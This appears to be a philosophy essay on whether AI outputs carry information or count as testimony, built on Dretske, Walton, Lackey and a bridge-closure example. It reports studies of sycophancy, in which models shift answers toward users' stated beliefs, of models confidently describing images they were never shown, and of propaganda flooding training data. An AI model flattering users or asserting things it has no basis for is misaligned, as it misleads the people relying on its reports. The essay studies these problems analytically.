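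Each condition has its critics. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* supports sensitivity with a lottery example. Someone who believes that they will lose just because the chance of losing is 99.99% may have a true, reliable and safe belief, but the paper denies that they know they will lose, because they would have believed the same with the winning ticket in their hand. However, sensitivity, on Nozick's account, has the strange consequence that I know that I have hands but do not know that I am not a handless brain in a vat, though the second follows from the first. I would not believe that I had hands if I had none, but if I were a handless brain in a vat with a convincing illusion of having hands, I would still believe that I wasn't one. Sensitivity also places no useful condition on truths that could not have been false, such as those of mathematics.

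In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are unsafe. His evidence comes largely from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after someone alters its pixels in ways that people cannot see. How much this matters for the bridge camera depends on how easily such an alteration could have happened there. If nobody has any reason to tamper with the image, the possibility may be as remote as Goldman's barns in Sweden.

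### Dretske's theory of information

Fred Dretske, whose work Cohen and Meskin adapted, defined information in terms of probability. His *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) summarises the theory from his 1981 book. A signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone. On this view, false information is not a kind of information.

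In Dretske's example, a thermometer in his room correctly reads 72°F, and your room happens to be at the same temperature. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would not read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature, but it could do so even if yours were not. The reading is therefore true of your room but is not evidence about it. Cohen and Meskin add that if heat flowed between the two rooms, so that their temperatures were related, the thermometer would carry information about both.

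A lucky guess can likewise be true without carrying information. Dretske's *Epistemology and Information* describes eight employees who draw lots for an unpleasant job. Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo with his name on it. Reducing eight equally likely possibilities to one generates 3 bits of information, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the memo is perfectly reliable, all 3 bits reach the employer. Now suppose the messenger loses the memo, picks one of the eight names at random, and happens to write "Herman". The new memo is also true, but it carries no information about who lost, because each employee is still as likely to have lost as before. Similarly, the chatbot that guesses "closed" and happens to be right gives a true answer that carries no information.

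Dretske also distinguishes between a signal carrying information and that information causing a belief. Suppose you and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. If this pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know that they have. But you do not know this if any knock at the door would have convinced you, even though the pattern carried the information.

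His demand for a probability of exactly 1 has drawn the most criticism, but he had reasons for it. If 0.91 were enough, a message could pass through two links that each met the standard and still arrive with a probability below it. The information would then be lost even though each link had transmitted it. A high probability also does not seem to be enough for knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know before you look that a ball drawn at random is red.

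Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks Dretske is mistaken to require that a signal make what it reports certain, because real signals seldom do, though he doesn't think the mistake is fatal to Dretske's general plan. Dretske replied that people always calculate such probabilities with some conditions held fixed. For example, nobody counts the chance that a voltmeter's spring will suddenly behave like putty. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, thinks this reply is not enough. Even if we can ignore faulty wiring in a doorbell, children do ring doorbells and run away, so a ring does not make it certain that a visitor is there.

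Scarantino separates incremental information from overall support, which Dretske's definition combines. A signal carries incremental information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state. The overall support it gives is how probable the state is once the signal has arrived. A signal can raise a probability a great deal and still leave it low. Incremental information is a looser notion than Dretske's and fits most evidence better. It is close to the notion Cohen and Meskin use when they say that the thermometer's reading makes the probability of a temperature of 72°F "much higher".

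### Barometers and common causes

A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm, although the storm does not cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both. *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception* argues from such common causes that two things can be lawfully correlated without either causing the other. The paper therefore denies that successful perception must depend causally on what a person perceives.

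It is harder to settle whether the reading depends counterfactually on the storm. On Lewis's standard interpretation, it does not. We hold the past fixed until just before the event we are imagining away, so the pressure still drops and the barometer still falls, but something prevents the storm at the last moment. It is also natural to reason that if no storm had been coming, the pressure would not have dropped and the barometer would have read higher, but Lewis rejects this "backtracking" reasoning as a test of causation.

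Both ways of reasoning are useful. To find out whether storms push barometer needles, one should hold the past fixed, but to decide whether to take an umbrella, one can reason backwards from the needle to the pressure and then forwards to the rain. The claim that a trustworthy report "would have been different if the fact had been different" is therefore ambiguous. On Lewis's reading, it would exclude the barometer and the chatbot with the wind gauge, even though both can be good evidence.

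### Accuracy and information: the bridge

Suppose the bridge is open on 98% of days. One source answers "open" every day without checking. It is right 98% of the time, but its answer is worthless as evidence. The probability of hearing "open" is 1 if the bridge is open and 1 if it is closed, so the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is also 1. A driver who thought there was a 2% chance of closure before asking should still think so afterwards.

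A second source answers "closed" on 95% of the days when the bridge is closed and on 5% of the days when it is open. It is right 95% of the time, so it is less accurate than the first. Over 1,000 days, its answers would on average look like this:

| | Bridge closed (20 days) | Bridge open (980 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "closed" | 19 | 49 |
| Answer "open" | 1 | 931 |

The likelihood ratio of the source's answer "closed" is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19. Multiplying the old odds of closure, 2 to 98 or 1 to 49, by this ratio gives new odds of 19 to 49. The probability of closure therefore rises from 2% to 19/68, or about 28%. The table gives the same result, since the bridge is closed on 19 of the 68 days when the source answers "closed". If the source answers "open", the probability of closure falls to 1 in 932, or about 0.1%.

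In Scarantino's terms, "closed" carries a lot of incremental information but gives little overall support. The bridge is still probably open, but a driver with a plane to catch has a good reason to check before setting out. A driver who relied on the first source would arrive at a closed bridge on all 20 closed days. The second source would give a warning on 19 of those days, but would also give 49 false alarms.

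A source can be wrong every time and still be fully informative. Suppose it answered "closed" whenever the bridge was open, and "open" whenever it was closed. Anyone who had noticed this could use its answers to find out the state of the bridge with certainty. Accuracy measures how often the answers match the facts, while information depends on whether the answers vary with the facts. A source that always gives the more common answer can therefore score well on accuracy while providing no information.

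The figure of 28% depends on how often the bridge is closed as well as on the source. If the bridge were closed on half of all days, the same answer with the same likelihood ratio would make closure 95% probable. A likelihood ratio can also hide differences within a source's record. Dretske imagines a meter that is perfectly reliable below 100 and erratic above it, used by people who do not know about the fault. When it reads 84, the quantity is 84, but philosophers disagree about whether the users know this, because they would have trusted a reading of 104 just as readily. Dretske takes no side and treats which readings to count as a choice that the mathematics does not settle. A chatbot's users face the same choice when its record is good on major bridges and poor on minor ones.

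### Changing an input and watching the output

Researchers can't measure any of these quantities from a single answer, so they run experiments. They can ask a system the same question with one thing changed in its input and compare the answers. For example, an experimenter might edit the notice to list the bridge as open and keep everything else the same. Because a model's answers can vary by chance, the experimenter runs each version many times. If the model answers "closed" much less often with the edited notice, the notice affects its answer in those conditions.

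Editing the notice while the wind stays the same tests for a direct effect on the answer, which gives better evidence of causation than a correlation in the system's past records. Ay (2020) points out in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* that mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, does not necessarily reflect causal flow. Past answers might have agreed with notices only because both followed the wind.

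But the experiment tests only the link between the notice and the answer, and a forged notice would produce the same result. To find out whether the answer carries information about the bridge, the experimenter also needs to know whether notices change when the bridge opens or closes. An effect on the answer also doesn't show that the content of the notice was responsible. Deleting the notice might change the answer from "closed" to "open" merely because the model associates official notices with closures. Changing only the word "closed" to "open" in the notice is a better test of whether the model used what the notice stated.

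An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. Suppose the system has two documents that both list the bridge as closed. The experimenter removes one, and the answer is still "closed". Perhaps the model had ignored that document. Perhaps it had relied on that document alone and used the other only as a backup. Or perhaps both had contributed. Removing the other document instead need not settle the matter, because either document alone is enough to produce the answer whether one is a backup or both contribute. The model's memory may also act as a backup, which complicates tests on retrieved documents.

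An experimenter can remove both documents to test whether they matter together, and make them disagree to see which one determines the output. But the other document may still have contributed when the two agreed. To tell a backup from a joint cause, the experimenter would have to examine the steps in between, as Lewis did with the bullet, and find out which document's content was affecting the computation at those steps.

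A report that would stay the same under such a change can also be good evidence. If someone could stop a storm without altering the air pressure, the barometer would read the same, and it would still be a good guide to ordinary storms. Two agreeing sources can be better evidence than one even when neither is needed to produce the answer. Suppose both documents have the error rates of the second source, and their errors are independent. If both list the bridge as closed, their likelihood ratios multiply to 361, and the probability of closure rises to about 88%. If one document is a copy of the other, it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 28%. In either case, removing one document could leave the answer at "closed".

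## Whose beliefs shape a machine's output

The system that turns the bridge camera's image into the sentence "The bridge is closed today" resembles a machine that Walton imagined in *Transparent Pictures*. His machine detects the light from a scene and prints a description of it. Nobody's beliefs about the scene affect the text, so the machine passes the test about belief that most paintings fail. Yet Walton thought it obvious that a person reading the printout would not see the scene.

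His reason was that readers confuse things whose names are similar, such as "cat" and "cot", rather than things that look alike. This is a good reason to deny that reading about something is seeing it, but the printout may still be good evidence, as a Geiger counter's output is.

The Descriptive Camera, built in 2012, looked much like Walton's machine. Pressing its shutter sent a webcam image to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where a worker typed a description that the camera then printed (Richardson, *Descriptive Camera*). Each shot cost $1.25 and took three to six minutes (Popular Photography, *Descriptive Camera*, 2012). One printout described a cupboard "which is ugly and old" (Blackall, *How many words is a picture worth?*, 2012). The ugliness was the worker's opinion, and if the worker had mistaken the cupboard for a wardrobe, the printout would have repeated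 the mistake. The camera was therefore closer to the explorer with a sketchbook than to Walton's machine.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, now do this job without the worker. Their typical mistakes seem to follow what is normal for the thing pictured, rather than similar looks or similar words. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 models count, using 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair showed the normal number of some part, and the other showed a different number, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the normal number. Replacing a word such as "parrot" in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the expectation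 seems to have come from recognising the animal in the picture. A warning that some images were altered raised accuracy only to 53.8%.

Some models even describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models then also refused some questions about valid images.

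### Generated pictures of Lincoln

Magnus considers machines that work in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. When Magnus asked a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat, it produced a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom at the back of his head.

The argument for likening this picture to a photograph is that it passes Walton's test about belief. Magnus typed a prompt, but the face that appeared depended on Lincoln's real face, which shaped the photographs the developers used to train the generator, and not on Magnus's beliefs about it. The long chain of copies does not undermine this argument. In the 1890s *McClure's Magazine* printed a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype of Lincoln, and if people can see Lincoln in the daguerreotype, they can see him in the magazine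 too.

Magnus thinks it is wrong to conclude that we see Lincoln in the generated picture as we do in a photograph, but finds the argument hard to rebut. Replying that the picture merely depicts Lincoln, as a penny does, doesn't show that it fails the test, because many photographs also depict things. Another reply is that users normally choose among several results and revise their prompts, so their beliefs influence the picture. That is true of much generated art, but Magnus kept the first result. The engineers' beliefs about data and algorithms influenced the picture, but their beliefs about Lincoln mattered no more than Magnus's.

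A critic could also deny that the picture depends on how Lincoln looked. Magnus answers that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the photographs would have shown it, and the generated face would probably have been different. The training images no doubt included paintings too, but someone could train a generator on photographs alone.

Magnus accepts the reply drawn from Walton's example of a describing machine. Because an image generator starts from text, it can make mistakes that come from the wording. A request for an orange colour scheme can produce fruit, and "Ehbruham Lynkon" produced a man who looked little like Lincoln. In *AI can't let me see Karl Marx*, the prompt "Karl Marks" produced, among other things, a jar of ointment. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs.

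Whether the generated picture of Lincoln is evidence depends on which part of it a viewer relies on. The face varies with Lincoln's real face, so someone who had never seen him could learn roughly what he looked like. The pom-pom does not vary with anything he wore, and a viewer cannot tell this difference from the picture alone. The name is another weak point, because the generator connected "Abraham Lincoln" with a face through photographs that people had labelled with his name, presumably believing that they showed him. If those people had all mislabelled pictures of another man, the generator would have repeated their error. So identifying the face as Lincoln's depends on people's beliefs, even though the shape of the nose may not.

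### Authors, raters and the model's expectations

With a language model, beliefs enter much earlier, when people write the training text. A camera records a nose that the photographer never noticed, but a person who writes "The bridge is closed" normally believes it or wants others to believe it. If the writers' beliefs and intentions were the same, the training text would be the same whether or not the bridge was closed, except for text that instruments generate, such as sensor logs.

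Honest authors who make unrelated mistakes often correct one another, but coordinated authors do not. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a Russian propaganda operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood the training data of language models. A reader who knew where the articles came from would treat them as close to a single source. Next-token prediction does not make this adjustment, so TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian-language data before training. State media can also make up much of the web text in a language with few speakers online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media's share of web data reaches 17.8% for Uyghur.

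Raters' beliefs can also shape a model's output, because their choices between answers help to set its weights. A rater who believes a falsehood may reward answers that repeat it. Raters may also reward agreement itself. *FIGS* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues that linked models' habit of adopting the user's view to a preference for agreeable answers, both in people and in networks that predict people's preferences. This explanation is contested, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows.

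Whether the model itself has beliefs matters to whether it can be a speaker, but Walton's test requires only something that, like a painter's belief, shapes the output independently of the scene. The models that gave a four-eared rabbit two ears had something of this kind.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied how such expectations compete with the image. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. They counted a picture as a conflict only if the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. On their main set, eleven open models gave the answer the image supported in 64% to 82% of conflicts. Blurring the image made that answer less likely, and so did a stronger expectation. Removing the colour from the unexpected object reduced the preference for the correct answer in most models, while removing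 it from an equal area elsewhere had little effect.

The effects of clarity and expectation were additive on a log-odds scale. Bayesian reasoning has the same form, because multiplying prior odds by a likelihood ratio means adding their logarithms. Reporting a parrot can be sensible when the picture is a blur and nearly every pirate in the training data has one. However, additivity doesn't show that the models give each factor the right weight, and the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in held-out cases.

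Even if the model weighted the image and the expectation ideally, a user could not tell from the word "parrot" which one produced it. A user who already expected a parrot may take the answer as confirmation, and so count the same expectation twice.

### How far answers follow the user

The user's own beliefs, which differ from one conversation to the next, can also shape the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures one form of it directly by keeping a claim the same and varying what the user appears to believe about it.

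The researchers collected 349 factual claims, for example that daily social media use raises anxiety and depression scores in adolescents by more than a stated amount. For each claim, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 32 prompts from users who ranged from sceptical to convinced, and eighteen models answered the resulting 11,000 or so prompts. The two models that wrote the prompts then judged how probable each user and each answer made the claim sound, by estimating what someone with that attitude would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim was true. The researchers dropped cases in which the two estimates differed by more than 0.2.

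If v is the probability that the user expresses and c the probability that the answer expresses, they fit this line for each claim:

logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

Here logit(x) is the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The constant α accounts for some claims being more plausible than others, and β is how much the answer changes when the user's view changes. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100.

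People ought to change their minds when someone gives them new evidence, so a score that counted this as pandering would be useless. Botas and colleagues therefore chose claims on which a user was unlikely to have information the model lacked, had the prompts written without new evidence, and removed any prompt in which either judge found some. They also separated conversation from instructions, such as a doctor's request for a report recommending discharge because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". They kept only instructions where questioning a false assumption seemed important.

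These were the scores of some leading models in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

For example, a model might give a claim a probability of 50% if the user seemed undecided. With a score of 28, it would give about 40% to a user who puts the claim at 20%, and about 60% to one who puts it at 80%. With a score of 70, the answers would be about 27% and 73%, so each user would find support for what they already thought. With a score of 1, the two answers would be almost the same.

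The ranking of the models is more reliable than their exact scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one of the two prompt-writing models than on prompts from the other, so a score near zero is an average over prompts that gave different results. The choice of judge also changed the scores for instructions by 6 to 34 points. The tests were in English and covered only single exchanges. Wording affects other tests of sycophancy too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that results change substantially when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

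Walton's test checks whether the output varies with the facts when beliefs are held fixed. Botas and colleagues instead hold the claim fixed and measure whether the output varies with a belief, so a low score on their test doesn't show that the output depends on the facts. The source that answers "open" every day would score zero, because its answer depends on neither the user's beliefs nor the state of the bridge. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid views could do well on their test.

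### Phones that add detail to the moon

In March 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon until it had no fine detail, displayed it on a computer screen, and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) reports that the phone's picture showed detail not visible on the screen. The user also pasted a plain grey square onto the blurred moon, and the phone added lunar detail to the square, according to Android Authority (2023).

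Samsung denied placing an existing image over the photograph. Samsung (2023) explains that the software recognises the moon, combines more than ten frames, and then applies a "detail enhancement engine" based on deep learning. In another test, the phone sharpened a blurred full moon but not a blurred half moon beside it. HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?* took this as a sign of an overlay. Samsung's account would explain the result equally well if the software enhanced only the shape it recognised. On either explanation, the light entering the lens did not determine the craters in the picture.

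The added detail did not depend on anyone's opinion about the moon that night, so it is belief-independent in the same way as Lincoln's face. Its causal history leads back to the real moon through older photographs, and it is probably accurate, since the same side of the moon always faces the Earth. But if an asteroid had made a large new crater that night, the added detail would still have followed the old pictures. The moon's position in the frame, by contrast, came from that night's light. A court could therefore use the photograph as evidence that the moon was above a certain roof, but an astronomer could not rely on it to detect changes on the moon's surface.

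Generated detail is riskier for other subjects, because they don't look the same every time. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* says that the Pixel 11 Pro combines real frames at up to 30 times magnification, and beyond that uses generative AI to rebuild the image with new pixels. For the previous model, Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says that the software extrapolates details the sensor could not capture. Android Authority illustrates the risk with eight slightly different versions of one person produced by the same kind of algorithm, at most one of which can show the eyebrows correctly. Google does not apply the method to people, but in an early test Android Authority found that the method had drawn a passenger jet with an engine detached from the wing.

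### Evidence that passes through beliefs

Belief-independence protects a report from its maker's lies and mistakes about the facts. If a barrier is raised, a working camera will not show it lowered just because the operator expects that or has been paid to say so. This protection is more valuable when the people it removes from the process are more often wrong or dishonest.

Suppose a bridge inspector correctly judges 95% of damaged cables and 95% of sound ones. If the inspector always reports that judgement, a report of "damaged" has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19. If the inspector reports the opposite in a random 1% of cases, the ratio falls to about 16, and at 20% it falls to about 3.3. Lies and slips weaken the evidence more as they become more frequent, but passing through a belief does not in itself weaken it. A camera frozen on an old image involves no beliefs, yet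 its ratio is 1, which means its output is no evidence of the cable's current condition.

Information, as Cohen and Meskin define it, does not require belief, but a belief can still be one of the links, as when the inspector's opinion varies with the state of the cables. Magnus says that official blueprints also depend on what a drafter believed, and that believing them by default is a good policy if they are almost always accurate.

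An expert's beliefs can also bring out what is easy to miss in a photograph, as they do in a botanical drawing. Similarly, a radiologist can explain an X-ray to a patient who can see the image but cannot tell a tumour from a rib. The radiologist's report depends on training, judgement and honesty, and it is far better evidence for the patient than the unexplained image.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on questions about chest X-rays without showing it the images. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average by exploiting patterns in the questions. The model was not relaying a radiologist's opinion of the images, but the images did not influence its answers either. A patient who asked it "Is there a tumour on my X-ray?" would get the same answer whatever the X-ray showed.

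## What a speaker must contribute to testimony

A patient who hears about a tumour from a radiologist takes the word of someone who knows. If a language model examined the X-ray and gave the same answer, many philosophers would say that there was nobody whose word the patient could take. One argument for this view starts from the causal link between a fact and a report:

1. Testimony gives evidence of a fact only if the fact helped to produce the report.
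2. When people testify, the fact helps to produce the report through the speaker's knowledge.
3. A language model has no knowledge.
4. So a language model's reports are not testimony.

The conclusion does not yet follow, because premise 2 describes how people testify, and facts might help to produce a machine's reports in some other way. The argument needs the stronger claim that there is no other way. The premises are also about evidence, and a speaker can testify without giving any, as does the speaker who insists that humans spontaneously combust all the time. At most, the argument could show that a model's reports are not testimonial evidence, which is the evidence a hearer gets by taking a speaker's word.

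### Does the fact have to help produce the report?

Premise 1 is close to what Šekrst calls the Causation Condition, under which a report is testimonial evidence for a state only if the state helped to produce it. The tape recording about rain did not meet this condition.

The condition requires only that this particular report be sensitive to the state. The suggested test is to ask whether the report would have changed if the state had been different and the prompt the same. The condition does not require the report to be accurate or the speaker to be reliable in general. It also does not mention knowledge, and Šekrst thinks it holds whether or not speakers must know what they say.

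The test can give a different result from the condition. Suppose a man sees rain and truthfully tells his flatmate about it, but would have lied if it had been dry, because he wants her to stay at home. The rain helped cause his report, but he would have said the same thing without it. If he says "It's raining" whatever the weather, his saying so does not make rain any more probable. This case is consistent with Šekrst's condition, which is meant to be only necessary, but it suggests that the test is a better guide to evidence than the causal history alone.

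The condition may also be unnecessary, since it rules out the chatbot with the wind gauge. It would also rule out a colleague who sees the trees bending and tells you that the bridge must be closed, although you would naturally say that you learned this from her. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only if "helped to produce" covers common causes such as the wind, as Goldman's theory did.

### The creationist teacher

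The best-known case against premise 2 comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In it, a creationist science teacher teaches evolution well because it is her job, and she keeps her opinion to herself. On the usual assumption that people know only what they believe, she does not know that evolution happened. Yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. Pritchard (2026) says in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that they "can and should rely on" what she tells them.

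The teacher's lessons are still linked to the facts. Evolution left fossils and other traces, biologists studied them, textbook authors wrote down the biologists' conclusions, and the teacher follows the textbooks. If the traces had led biologists to a different theory, she would be teaching that one. Her disbelief in evolution does not break this link because she does not let her own beliefs affect her lessons.

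Suppose another teacher believes in evolution but has lost the textbook. He makes up an account of how whales evolved, convinces himself of it, and happens to be right. His pupils hear a true account that he believes, but they are relying on a guess. In these two classrooms, whether the pupils gain knowledge seems to depend on the link through the textbook, not on what the teacher believes.

Lackey's teacher still understands the textbook and believes that it gives the standard theory. An opponent of AI testimony could therefore weaken premise 2 to require only that the speaker know what a good source says. Suppose the teacher falls ill, and an assistant who speaks no English reads her notes aloud from a phonetic script. The pupils could still learn about evolution, but it would be natural to say that they learned it from the teacher or the textbook, not from the assistant. A model that restates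 the road authority's notice may be in the assistant's position. The driver can still learn that the bridge is closed, even if only the road authority is testifying.

### Can knowledge come from a source that lacks it?

Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, asks whether AI systems can give people knowledge that the systems do not have. A counter-closure principle traces knowledge back to its source. In Baggio's version for testimony, if a hearer knows something and believes it solely on the basis of a speaker's testimony, then the speaker knows it too. This is a precise form of the transmission view. Because the principle applies only to beliefs based solely on testimony, a driver who reads "closed" and also sees the lowered barrier may know that the bridge is closed whether or not the chatbot knows it.

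If the creationist's pupils know that evolution happened, this principle is false. Its defenders could deny that the pupils know, perhaps because a teacher with her views might easily have slipped creationism into the lesson. But if the school inspects lessons closely and she has never departed from the textbook, the risk of that may be no greater than with a colleague who believes in evolution.

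Defenders could also retreat to what Baggio calls a "first-link" principle, on which at least the first person in a chain of testimony must know. The biologists meet this requirement for the pupils, and the official who posted the notice meets it for a driver who reads a model's restatement. The camera system is a harder case because it may report the closure before anybody knows about it. If the driver gains knowledge in that case, defenders of the principle must say that the driver is reading an instrument, not receiving testimony. That seems reasonable, but it means that the same sentence in the same chat window could be either testimony or an instrument reading, depending on whether anyone already knew about the closure.

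Baggio also attacks the corresponding principle for inference, that nobody can know a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise they don't know. In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch, thinks "It is exactly 2:58", and concludes that he is not late. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late. By contrast, suppose someone sees a classmate called Nogot driving a Ford, wrongly concludes that Nogot owns it, and infers that somebody in the class owns a Ford. The inferred conclusion is true only because another classmate, Havit, owns one, and the person does not know that somebody in the class owns a Ford.

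According to Baggio, the cases differ because the man could still reason from "It is about 2:58" if he learned that his watch was slightly wrong, whereas somebody who learned that Nogot owned no Ford would have nothing left to reason from. Critics reply that the man was justified in the approximate belief all along, and that his knowledge came from this belief. Baggio finds it odd that a one-minute error in a watch should change which belief a person reasons from.

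Whoever is right, the man's knowledge still depends on a watch that keeps roughly accurate time. A stopped watch that happened to show 2:58 would have led him to the same true conclusion, but he would not have known it. Similarly, if a chatbot with a working camera says that the bridge closed at 6:02 when it actually closed at 6:01, a driver can still learn from the chatbot that the bridge was shut by 6:30.

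### Whether a model knows or means anything

Most philosophers in this debate accept premise 3. Pritchard argues that generative AI imitates human writing without understanding it, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve what it writes. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever disagree, arguing that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts. Peter Graham examined their case at the UC Irvine conference, where Yunlong Cao argued for the opposite view. Cao says that experts could in principle explain any output by going through the steps of the algorithm, so nobody needs to explain it by attributing a mind to the computer. This argument seems insufficient, because a complete account of a person's neurons would not obviously show that the person had no beliefs.

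Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. This problem comes before any question about knowledge. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she takes the object there for an animal, though everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps to settle what "bat" means on this occasion. They argue that all words depend on intentions in a similar way, since any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language.

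Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots' outputs, but on their view the outputs are not testimony. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. Readers interpret chatbots in the same way. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", readers take it to mean the animals because that reading is more likely to teach them something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people gain knowledge from these outputs.

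Ersatz meaning requires no link to the facts, since the ant's trail has it. But a trail that spelled "The bridge is closed" would not be evidence that the bridge was closed, while the camera system's output would be. To learn about the bridge, a reader therefore needs the string to vary with the bridge's state, whatever gives the string its meaning.

One objection compares a language model with a photocopier, which has no intentions but makes meaningful copies of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a copy is meaningful only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote. They say a language model is not sensitive to meaning at all, because training would have produced the same weights if everyone had written the same sentences but meant quite different things by them. This is true, but the photocopier would also have made the same marks whatever Carson had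 meant. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a model usually composes new sentences, so there may be no original whose meaning it could preserve.

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) deny that meaning requires intentions. They argue that meaning is "a low bar" and that even a person's words can depart from what the person had in mind. They add that calling a chatbot's text meaningful does not endorse it.

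Cappelen and Dever propose that causes can determine what a system refers to in place of intentions, so that it can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the relevant information in its training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model which tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. Even if the proposal succeeds, it links the model's words to a thing but not to a fact about it. Years of reports about one bridge could make a model's words refer to that bridge without making its answer depend on whether the bridge is closed today.

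### Instruments, reports and make-believe

People may be able to learn from an AI's output even if it is not ordinary testimony. In an abstract for the UC Irvine conference, John Greco lists four models of how generative AI might produce or pass on knowledge. The system could be an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. He suggests that different models may suit different technologies.

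Each of these accounts would put the link to the bridge in a different place. If the camera system is an instrument, its output has to vary with the barrier, but the system need not understand the word "closed". If the system is an agent, the link presumably has to run through something like knowledge or skill in the system, which would exclude a malfunction that happened to give the right answer. An extended agent might consist of the driver and the system together, much as some philosophers count a notebook as part of its owner's memory. The driver's habit of checking odd answers would then be part of the link. In a group agent, such as a road authority that uses a model to write its notices, the engineers who inspect the bridge could supply the link even if the model received no images.

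Ted Mark, who spoke at the same conference, treats a model's output as an indirect report, like "The doctor says you should rest." On Mark's account, a user may believe a claim on this basis under four conditions:

- some speaker is an authority on the subject
- that speaker has asserted the claim
- the model reliably reports what the speaker asserted
- the user justifiably believes that the model is reliable in this respect

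The link to the facts has two stages, since the authority must be right about the bridge and the model must be right about what the authority said. This account fits a model that restates the notice, and it fits the creationist teacher, who in effect reports what biologists say. It does not fit the camera system, because no authority has said anything. Less obviously, it also does not fit an answer from memory. The road authority may often have written "The bridge is closed today", but each time it was making a claim about a different day.

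Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" writing that its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when a tourist uses it to get around Brussels, so a user's intentions alone do not seem to settle what a map represents. On the account Ruyant has defended, norms of appropriate use settle it. Ruyant applies this account to language models, whose developers filter the training text, reward some kinds of answer, and intend people to use the result in certain ways. On this view, talking to a chatbot means taking part in a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, had already proposed a make-believe account, and connects it with the study of scientific instruments.

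Make-believe requires no link to the facts. An answer saying that the bridge is closed could be a perfect example of appropriate writing on a day when the bridge is open. But people can learn facts from fiction. The audience at a historical play may learn the real date of a battle, provided the playwright looked it up. Similarly, if a driver learns about the bridge by taking part in a fiction, something such as a notice or a camera image must have brought information about the bridge into that fiction. Reynolds does not dispute Ruyant's conclusion, but holds that what a system represents and whether it can detect and correct a new error are separate questions.

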